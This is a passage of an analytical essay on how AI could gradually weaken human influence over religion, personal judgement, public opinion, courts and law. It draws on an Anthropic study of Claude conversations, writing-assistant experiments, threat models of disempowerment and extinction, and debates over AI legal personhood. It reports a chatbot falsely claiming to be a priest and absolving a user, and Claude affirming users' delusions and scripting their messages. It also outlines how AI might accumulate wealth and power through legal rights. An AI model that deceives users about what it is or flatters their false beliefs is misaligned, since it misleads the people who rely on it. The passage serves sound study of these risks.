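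A rite can also be invalid because the wrong speaker performs it, even if every word is correct. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay group in California, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and took at least one of them through confession and absolution. Within days the group removed the chatbot's collar and title. Church rules already made the absolution invalid, so no Catholic authority had to decide whether it counted.

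Catholic sacraments are also stricter than the ceremonies Austin described, in which a missing intention left the act hollow but valid. The minister must intend to do what the Church does, or there is no sacrament. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even a non-Christian, but they need that intention. A machine could qualify only if the Church decided that it was a person capable of intention.

Teaching is less well protected, because the Church already separates drafting documents from approving them. Two Vatican departments prepared the note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, and Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. If AI had written every sentence, his approval would presumably have had the same effect. A pope could therefore end up like the head of planning, approving documents he had not thought through.

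The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) tells Catholics to use AI only as a tool that complements human intelligence. It states that "only the human person can be morally responsible" and that wisdom of the heart cannot come from machines. It also warns that anyone who puts AI in God's place commits idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak.

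Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests not to prepare homilies with AI. He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use, and that "AI will never be able to share the faith". The first reason concerns deskilling, and a priest could address it by writing every second homily himself. The second would still apply if AI wrote better homilies than any priest, because Leo thinks parishioners want to see that the man in front of them has faith. He does not object to every use of AI. According to thetimes.gr (2026), the Vatican announced at about the same time a system for translating liturgical texts into as many as 60 languages. But in 2025 he refused to let somebody build an AI version of him that would give private audiences online.

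### Chatbots and AI-written sermons

Believers can consult a chatbot without anyone's permission. *The New York Times* reported in September 2025 that one app, Bible Chat, had passed 30 million downloads, though many people never reopen an app they download. Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI*, describes AI-generated preachers with audiences in the millions. A Hindu monk, Swami Sarvapriyananda, told Anis that AI may help with information but "can't actually transmit spirituality". Some gurus have nevertheless released their own chatbots, and ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that seekers like receiving spiritual insights without being judged.

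It matters who is responsible for an AI that gives religious advice. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, has created an AI double that answers his congregation's questions around the clock, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. This is delegation, because a church member who gets bad advice can complain to Lester on Sunday, and he can correct the double or switch it off. Someone who takes advice from an invented monk on social media has nobody to complain to.

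A writer in J. Weekly describes authority shifting in a WhatsApp group. Somebody asked whether they could walk down a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath. The others offered jokes and half-answers until one of them posted a screenshot from Rebbe.io, an experimental chatbot that draws on Jewish texts, with a ruling and its sources. Nobody had appointed Rebbe.io as an authority, but if the group gets used to waiting for its rulings, it will be treating the chatbot much as the people in John Searle's example treated Sally.

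Some chatbots decline to act as religious authorities. When Brand, in *The Robot Rabbi*, asked ChatGPT-5 to be his rabbi, it replied that it could not give final rulings but could act as a study partner. CSIS found that ChatGPT would not issue fatwas. These refusals result from how OpenAI trained its models, so the company could reverse them. Even if it doesn't, a user can treat a study partner's suggestion as a ruling.

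Clergy use AI as well. Josh Franklin, a rabbi on Long Island who later spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar Religion and AI*, delivered a sermon written by ChatGPT around the end of 2022 and told his congregation only afterwards. In a 2024 survey by Barna, a Christian research company, 12% of American pastors were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43% saw merit in using it for preparation and research. At a meeting of Indian church leaders in 2026, described in Christian Daily International's *‘AI cannot pray for us’*, an AI specialist told pastors that they must take full ownership of whatever they preach. A pastor who does so has handed over only the drafting to AI. Still, if thousands of pastors ask the same model about the same scripture reading, their sermons may become more alike, as seems to have happened with AI-assisted research.

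### Whether people trust a machine that preaches

The best experiments on robot preachers are a few years old. Joshua Conrad Jackson and co-authors (2023) first surveyed 398 visitors to Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, who had just heard either a human priest or Mindar, a robot that preaches on the Heart Sutra. Those who had heard the robot found it less credible and gave less money. The visitors had not been assigned at random, so the two groups might have differed to begin with. The researchers therefore randomly assigned 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from a priest or from a robot called Pepper. The robot again did worse, and its listeners were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple.

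Both robots were clumsy by today's standards, which might explain the results. A third study avoided this problem by giving 274 American Christians a sermon to read and telling half of them that AI had written it. That half found it less credible, partly because they doubted that AI could think or feel. Jackson's group argues that people commit to a religion when its leaders seem to believe it themselves. This supports Leo's second reason, but it also gives preachers a motive to hide their use of AI, since following the Reform rabbis' rule on disclosure would make their sermons less credible.

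More recent evidence is mixed. In late 2024 a chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months. Two thirds of the roughly 230 visitors who gave feedback called the conversation a spiritual experience, though people who choose to talk to an AI Jesus are probably more open to it than most. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of US adults said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Yet Barna found later that year that nearly a third of US adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. The two findings are compatible, since some of that third may not trust pastors much.

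### Beliefs that begin with AI

At Davos, Harari also imagined AIs founding a new religion that wins millions of followers, and asked whether governments would grant its AI missionaries freedom of religion. He thinks such a religion is plausible because nearly every religion already claims a non-human source.

Something faintly like a religion formed around chatbots in 2025. *Rolling Stone* reported in May on people who had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that they had a cosmic mission. In September the writer Adele Lopez described online communities in which users and their chatbots exchanged mystical texts about spirals and awakening. Some of the texts were meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Nobody has a reliable count of the believers. Many of them relied on one model, GPT-4o, and therefore on the decisions of OpenAI, which withdrew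 it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

AI systems also produce religious language when no believer is in the conversation. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other in 2025, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and many ended in expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity. This was a tendency in the text, and no community remained after the conversations ended.

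The best-known example of religion among AI agents is Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed faith in which memory is sacred. Agents began posting its scripture within days of the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January 2026, and the story made news worldwide. But the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and those people could tell their agents what to post. The agents gave up nothing to join, and there is little sign that people took the faith seriously.

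Harari's prediction has not yet come true, but a young religion's small following is weak evidence of how large it will become. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity had about 1,000 followers in the year 40 and grew by roughly 40% a decade. At that rate it would have had only 29,000 followers in the year 140 and more than six million by the year 300.

### The most exposed system, or the most resistant

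People influence their religions by arguing about what scripture means, choosing their teachers, giving money and staying away, though many believers would say that doctrine, like a theorem, ought not to change to suit their wishes. This influence is a form of implicit control, and religion depends on it more than law, science or medicine do, because a church can't function without willing members.

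Guidance is the part of religious work most exposed to AI. A legislature would have to act before AI could replace a judge, and Utah had to waive its rules before AI could renew a prescription. No rule has to change for a Muslim to ask a chatbot instead of a mufti, and the mufti may not notice. Some people gain from this, such as a teenager in a strict community who can ask a chatbot what she could never ask her rabbi, or a believer who can search the sources and argue with the clergy. But whoever trains the model gains some say in what counts as the ordinary Muslim or Jewish answer.

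Refusing AI is also easier in religion than elsewhere. The Skver Hasidim banned AI after ChatGPT appeared, calling it a "window to heresy", according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026). *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other strictly Orthodox rabbis see AI as a threat to the whole social fabric. Such communities can refuse AI because they have no faster rivals to fear. People who regret relying on a chatbot can also go back to a rabbi the next day without first having to win a lawsuit or an election.

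Religion is probably the most resistant of the four fields to outright displacement, because its rites need particular people and its members can leave. It is more likely that clergy will keep performing ceremonies but people will take their religious questions to AI. That could weaken the clergy later, since a young rabbi learns to rule by sitting beside an older one as people bring in questions, such as whether a chicken is kosher. If they ask a chatbot instead, he will have the same ordination as his teacher but much less practice.

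## How personal reliance on AI weakens independent judgement

People who ask a chatbot about the Sabbath may also ask it about a failing marriage, a job offer or an election. This matters to institutions because votes, lawsuits and complaints can convey people's wishes only if people have formed wishes of their own. If most voters took their view of a housing policy from a chatbot, even a perfectly run election could mainly reflect what the chatbot had told them. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, connects gradual disempowerment with "cognitive surrender", which means letting an AI tool replace one's own thinking. The best data on how often anything like this happens come from Anthropic.

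### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

The four researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could leave her beliefs about the forest accurate but pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, which isn't her own view. Or she could know the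 facts and value the forest, but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position. Neither taking advice nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, counts as disempowerment by itself.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to cause one of these distortions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations such as routine coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, confirming a delusion counted as severe, while failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

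Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

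In the worst conversations, Claude told people they were right that they were being stalked, called their partners narcissists, or wrote their romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. People asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" without Claude pushing them towards anything, and they rarely objected to the answer.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not seem to be their own, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

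Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users showed regret about what they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained pleased. Developers use human ratings to train models, so a company that trained on raw approval might unintentionally make its product more disempowering. The researchers tested a standard preference model, a program that scores responses during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering responses much.

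To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People may have been relying on Claude more. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have complained about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase, but the researchers could not tell which causes mattered.

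The study covers only one company's product. It looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asked for a script in December could still write their own messages in June. It also doesn't compare the AI's responses with people's. A friend may also call someone's ex a narcissist after hearing only one side, and nobody knows how often that happens.

### From one conversation to a whole society

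The researchers expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the teams' work departs from what people value but still outcompetes unaided human work, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people are still involved. Individual distortions could also compound, because acting on a false belief shapes a person's later circumstances. But the researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen even without much of this distortion.

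The paper's own data give little support to the proposed link through competition. Distortion was most common in conversations about relationships, where there is no market competition, and least common in software development, where competition to use AI is fierce.

A link through public opinion is more plausible, but only if AI moves many people in the same direction. Errors that mislead voters in different directions largely cancel out, whereas even a slight shift can change the result if all the voters share it. *Playing with the dials of belief* gives the hypothetical example of a company making its assistants more soothing in political conversations. The change might quieten anger about policing but not anger about taxes, although nobody had set out to favour either cause. Several experiments have tested whether AI does move people in a common direction.

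### Shared words and shared opinions

The word "delve", which ChatGPT had spread through scientific abstracts, also became more common in speech for a time. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for it and similar words in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of words ChatGPT did not favour so that the result matched the frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than they had estimated.

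In another experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

A smaller study of podcasts by Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words overall, but no significant rise in "delve" and a fall in "crucial". In Yakura's data, use of "delve" also later fell below its old level, after people had come to associate it with AI and OpenAI had changed its models. Saying "delve" doesn't reduce anyone's influence, but these studies show that chatbots can change people's habits without their noticing, and that people may drop a habit once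 they recognise it.

AI has a similar effect on writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI preserved the core content but made the texts more alike. For political influence, it matters more whether AI changes the opinions readers perceive in a text.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points on a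 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7). They also rated these writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures.

ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek nearly always shifted readers' impressions in the same direction, so competition between companies does not prevent this convergence. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but in a follow-up experiment, warning people that AI tends to make writers seem that way changed neither how often they edited nor which version they chose.

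A council that received AI-assisted letters about a planning application would therefore think the objectors were calmer and more confident than they are. The letters might also help people whom councils tend to overlook. AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for the writers who had seemed least confident, and by only 2.6 for those who had seemed most confident. Just over half of the people who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

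AI can also change people's opinions. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty. The researchers gave some of them an autocomplete tool biased towards one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these people's views moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

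*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate the ones on the screen, much as the head of planning came to approve drafts without reading the files. The autocomplete experiments used a deliberately biased AI and measured opinions soon after people wrote their essays, so they don't show whether ordinary assistants have this effect or how long it lasts. A shift of half a point would change few firm votes, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

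A disclaimer also failed to protect people in these experiments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting students experience AI distortions in class, roughly as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened form of a disease. The paper does not test whether this works.

### Losing practice at cooperation

People mostly influence institutions in groups, and a group needs members who can ask for things and keep promises. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that AI could weaken these skills. The argument starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear that people will let machines run their civilisation and forget how to run it themselves. Rousse thinks people could lose the more basic capacity to care about things and act on them together.

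Rousse builds on Winograd and Flores, who saw language as a way to make commitments. If AI agents handle people's messages and schedules, people get less practice at making requests and promises, judging whether others have kept their word, and repairing the relationship when they haven't. Suppose a family's new second storey darkens a neighbour's kitchen, and the two households leave the dispute to their agents, which agree on compensation within minutes. Both households may be delighted. But if the council later decides to close their street, they will have to organise a protest with people they have never had to negotiate with.

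Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to put a vague unease into words. Rousse gives the example of the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a widespread kind of mistreatment and organise against it. A chatbot trained only on texts from before the phrase existed might have helped a woman write a polite complaint about a rude boss. This would have improved her letter, but it might have made her less likely to discover that her problem had no name yet.

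Rousse's argument is philosophical, not based on data. Executives have left their letters and diaries to secretaries for generations with no obvious loss of their ability to make promises. The Claude users who came back dozens of times to ask "what do I respond?" fit Rousse's description better, but conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions made up only about 1% of the total. Some of these repeat users may also never have been good at writing such messages. To find out whether AI weakened their ability, a researcher would have to measure how well they manage without it, as with the colonoscopy doctors.

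### People who see themselves as language models

People have long treated fluent speech as evidence of a mind. Capraro (2026, *LLMorphism*) suggests that large language models (LLMs) may lead them to reason in reverse and conclude that, because a program can talk like a person, a person may think like the program. Capraro calls this belief LLMorphism. It could spread by analogy, and also through vocabulary, as people start to call a colleague's mistake a "hallucination" or their own education "training data". Yuval Harari encouraged the same comparison with his remarks in Davos about autocomplete.

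Capraro accepts that people, like AI, predict and recombine what they have learned, but argues that similar output doesn't prove the two work the same way. Humans have bodies and needs, and have to live with the consequences of what they say.

The belief that people are text generators could make it easier to hand their work over to AI. Employers often judge staff by the documents they produce, so a manager who holds this belief may find replacing them natural as well as cheap. A hospital might mistake the wording of a diagnosis for the judgement behind it. People who think of a decision as the output of earlier inputs might also stop asking one another for reasons. Capraro presents these effects as hypotheses, and nobody has yet measured how common the belief is. Nurses, therapists and people who believe in a soul may well resist it.

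Even if the belief spread, that would not mean people should lose their say. Tenants are entitled to a voice in how their building is run because they live there, regardless of how their minds work. The belief is a bigger problem for anyone who wants judges to be human because they think humans reason in some special way.

### When AI improves judgement

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Few people have a friend with the knowledge and patience to do this. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

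People whom AI has corrected may still need its help the next time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper whose title reports that dialogues with AI reduce belief in misinformation but build "no lasting discernment skills". People also don't accept every correction. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70% of the time, and their beliefs after its corrections still closely matched their earlier views. This stubbornness makes AI less useful against misinformation, but it would also hinder anyone trying to spread misinformation with AI.

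The design of a tool can affect how well people judge their own part in its results. In the decision-making experiment in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, some students used ChatGPT freely and others had to reflect as they used it. Reflecting halved a self-serving bias in how students explained their right and wrong decisions.

The most promising evidence on public decisions comes from a 2024 Google DeepMind study, in which Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors tested an AI mediator with small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Each person privately wrote down an opinion. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised its draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

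These people had to form a view before they saw any AI text, and then say what was wrong with that text. Naaman takes a similar precaution by writing down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. A council that could not afford a human mediator for every planning dispute might be able to afford this approach, and the neighbour would still have to explain in his own words what bothers him about the dark kitchen.

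## How losses in one system spread and become hard to undo

Institutions often correct one another's failures. A court challenge helped to end the scoring system in Polish job centres after staff had almost stopped overruling it. States regulate companies, and outside researchers found the fault in the algorithm that passed over Black patients. If this continues, people who lose influence over one institution should be able to recover it with help from another.

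Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will keep correcting one another, because the channels they use to do so can carry harmful influence equally well. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI can spend part of the savings on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes people comfortable with the change. Looser rules and more accepting customers then let it replace more staff, which leaves it with more to spend.

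They also argue that protecting people in one system can move the problem to another. If AI takes people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A regulator that could block AI propaganda would also gain power over what people may say. Giving voters more direct control would guard against an overbearing state, but it would expose policy to AI's influence on public opinion.

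Institutions that could correct the others are also tempted to rely on AI. A court that might have corrected a hospital has its own backlog, and quick AI drafts appeal to judges as much as to doctors.

The tobacco industry, one of the paper's own examples, is evidence both for and against its argument, because the industry largely lost in the end. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. The paper leaves out this sort of recovery, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) finds the same omission in Kasirzadeh's account. Still, the recovery took decades and depended on researchers, lawyers and officials who could gather evidence without the industry's help.

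### One mistake, from a study to a court

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent analyses the hospital records of 60,000 people with rectal bleeding. It writes a study concluding that patients under 60 with no family history of bowel cancer can safely wait six months for a colonoscopy. But the analysis counts people as healthy if the hospital has no later record of cancer, and some of them got tired of waiting and were diagnosed with cancer elsewhere. A researcher signs the paper, and a reviewer who used AI to read it recommends publication.

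A medical society then has AI draft a guideline from several hundred studies, and the AI reduces this one to a sentence about waiting times. A committee of doctors approves the guideline. The bus driver is 58, and his notes don't mention his father's cancer, so his doctor puts him on the six-month list. By the time anyone examines him, the cancer has spread. He sues, but the court accepts the guideline as the standard of care, and he loses.

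The researcher had the best chance of catching the mistake, because she could have asked what happened to the patients who vanished from the records. The reviewer could have asked too, but saw only the paper. After publication, the mistake is much harder to catch. A committee member who checks the sentence about waiting times against the study will find that they match, and would have to reopen the data to find anything wrong. The doctor wouldn't find it either, because the guideline allows for a few cancers among people who wait, and she can't tell from a single case that there are too many.

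The driver's lawyer has a strong reason to go back to the data and might be able to pay an expert to help. But the legal question is mostly whether the doctor did what other doctors do, so even a strong criticism of the study might not win the case. Courts can reject what a whole profession does, but they rarely do. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington state held eye doctors liable for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their colleagues didn't routinely test patients under 40 either.

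After the judgment, doctors have a legal reason to follow the guideline. Fewer people under 60 get an early colonoscopy, so later studies have fewer early-screened patients to compare with those who waited. An AI that updates the guideline will find a study, a guideline and a judgment that all agree, though all three rest on the same mistake about missing patients. Kasirzadeh calls this an error cascade, in which a flaw in one AI's output grows as other systems build on it.

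Whether the people in the chain check the evidence separately matters more than how many of them there are. If four people each have an even chance of noticing a mistake, and each goes back to the evidence, it goes unnoticed one time in 16. If all four rely on one AI summary, so that either all of them notice or none do, it goes unnoticed half the time.

Something similar has happened without AI. In 2009 a European guideline recommended starting some patients on beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, before surgery. It relied partly on trials by the chair of the guideline committee, whose university dismissed him in 2011 for scientific misconduct. In 2013 another team pooled only the undisputed trials and found that the treatment raised deaths by 27%. The guideline changed the following year. People could correct it because other researchers had run their own trials and somebody was willing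 to reanalyze the evidence.

### Many small harms and one shock

In gradual disempowerment, hospitals and courts keep working, but people lose influence over them. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, these institutions stop working because many smaller harms from AI have left society unable to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people can't agree on what is happening because they no longer trust any source of news. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

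Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is a mixed example, since the same connections helped researchers produce several vaccines within a year. Her account allows for partial recoveries, but only if each one falls short of the last. She offers a thought experiment rather than evidence that this is happening.

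Gradual loss of human influence and sudden collapse can make each other worse. A hospital that can't work without AI is in much more trouble in a blackout than one that can. But a long blackout would also return influence to people, because it would switch off the AI and leave the survivors to run a ruined society themselves. Gradual loss without a collapse happens while the power stays on, which may make it harder to notice.

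### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure basic needs. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. The comparison is uncomfortable because those peoples first lost most of their land and a great many lives.

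Anyone who claims that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction has to explain how relative disempowerment becomes absolute. A shrinking share of the economy isn't enough. If the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of all income falls from 100% to 1%, people end up ten times richer.

People lose out on things whose supply can't grow a thousandfold, such as land. If people and AI-run companies spend the same fraction of their income on land, people end up with 1% of it, even though they can buy ten times as many phones as before. They would presumably spend much more of their income on food, and better farming might need less land. A government could also reserve farmland for people, but they would have to persuade it to, and relatively disempowered people no longer can.

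The history of famine gives this step some support. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food as usual in 1943, when around three million people died. A wartime boom had raised the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay. Sen also observed that famines don't happen in functioning democracies with a free press, because governments that have to face voters act in time. If Sen is right, political influence can keep people fed when they can't afford food.

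But such a rich economy could feed everyone for almost nothing. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires indifference as well as competition, and possibly damage that money couldn't make up for, such as pollution. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author on ARCHES, estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war, most likely by 2050. This is one researcher's judgement, and how people would go from comfort to hunger remains the least developed part of the case for extinction.

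### What would make a loss permanent

In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers, and staff went back to pen and paper. The health service cancelled thousands of appointments and took about four months to recover fully, but its hospitals stayed open because staff still knew how to run a ward without computers. Doctors who have never practised without AI might not have that skill. A hospital whose staff have lost it can rebuild it, but this takes years and somebody has to teach them.

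Skilled people are not enough to restore human control if the system has become too complex to run without AI. Kulveit and colleagues imagine laws that AI writes for other AI to apply, which citizens can't follow without help. A country that wanted human officials back would first have to simplify those laws, and it would probably need AI to do it.

Dependence on a few suppliers also makes losses harder to undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Most were working again within days. An institution that depends on a single AI company has a more lasting problem, since it has to accept new prices and new versions of the model. Downloadable models reduce this dependence considerably. People still run the suppliers, so the dependence concentrates power without ending human influence.

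A determined country could overcome all of these obstacles, though it might take a generation. If AI systems had legal rights, they could also go to court to stop that effort.

### AI as a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, such as the right to own property, sign contracts and sue. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, distinguish natural persons (human beings) from juristic persons, such as companies, which hold some of the same rights for practical reasons. They trace the idea to Pope Innocent IV, who explained in about 1250 how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul.

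A company can own a factory and keep it after every founder has died. If the company goes bankrupt, its shareholders usually lose only what they invested. In the United States, companies can spend money on political campaigns. But people make a company's decisions and can go to prison for them.

Harari noted in Davos that some countries already treat companies, rivers or even gods as legal persons. He warned that humans always make the decisions for these, whereas an AI could make its own. He urged leaders to decide soon whether AIs should be legal persons, before others decide for them.

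Four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho acted in 2022, mainly to stop rivers and animals from gaining rights, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed its ban in April 2026, 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Other states have considered similar bills, including Ohio, where the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI "nonsentient".

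AI has no such rights now, so the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from granting them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the state bills and laws it examined have no expiry date or procedure for reviewing new science. That seems a minor fault, since legislators can repeal a ban much more easily than they could take back rights that AI held. A bigger weakness is that the bans don't address whether AI can run a company that is itself a legal person, as AI Frontiers points out.

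Delaware may soon allow that. In July 2026 its Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai proposed a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that an AI agent would manage the company day to day and could direct it to buy property or sue. A single owner would have to keep it adequately funded but would otherwise be liable for its debts only in cases such as fraud. They argue that AI agents will do business regardless, and that a legal identity gives injured people an entity to sue.

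Some scholars go further and think AI should own property itself. An AI might obey the law to keep its property, and a judge could punish it by cutting off its computing power. This depends on whether an AI would respond to penalties as people do, which nobody knows yet. AI Frontiers, which favours keeping the option open, concedes that AI could use such rights to accumulate wealth and power, and that one company could create huge numbers of digital persons. Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until people were disempowered. They want a natural person in control of every AI system.

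The Delaware plan is still delegation. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would limit the trial to 30 months and require applicants to swear that they can terminate their AI agent. A committee that includes the state's chief justice would choose the participants.

Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies is also a small example of the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which economic power shapes policy. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. Corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary of State has mentioned the fees that AI-run companies could pay, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But in October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded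 documents about the plan and warned that federal legislation could follow.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the bill to allow this was still a draft in mid-November. If it passes, legislators would have to vote again to keep the programme going after 30 months. By then the AI-run companies might have customers, employees and money for lobbyists. The public would also have less information about the companies, because under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records they give regulators.

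## Whether people would notice in time and push back

Delaware can still end its trial of AI-run companies if enough people notice a problem and object. In August 2026, Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly leave out such reactions.

### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse. In Kulveit's account, for instance, a company that replaces its staff with AI lobbies for looser rules, but the dismissed staff never campaign for stricter ones. Jedlička also objects that both accounts treat the public as onlookers and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

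He traces these faults to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

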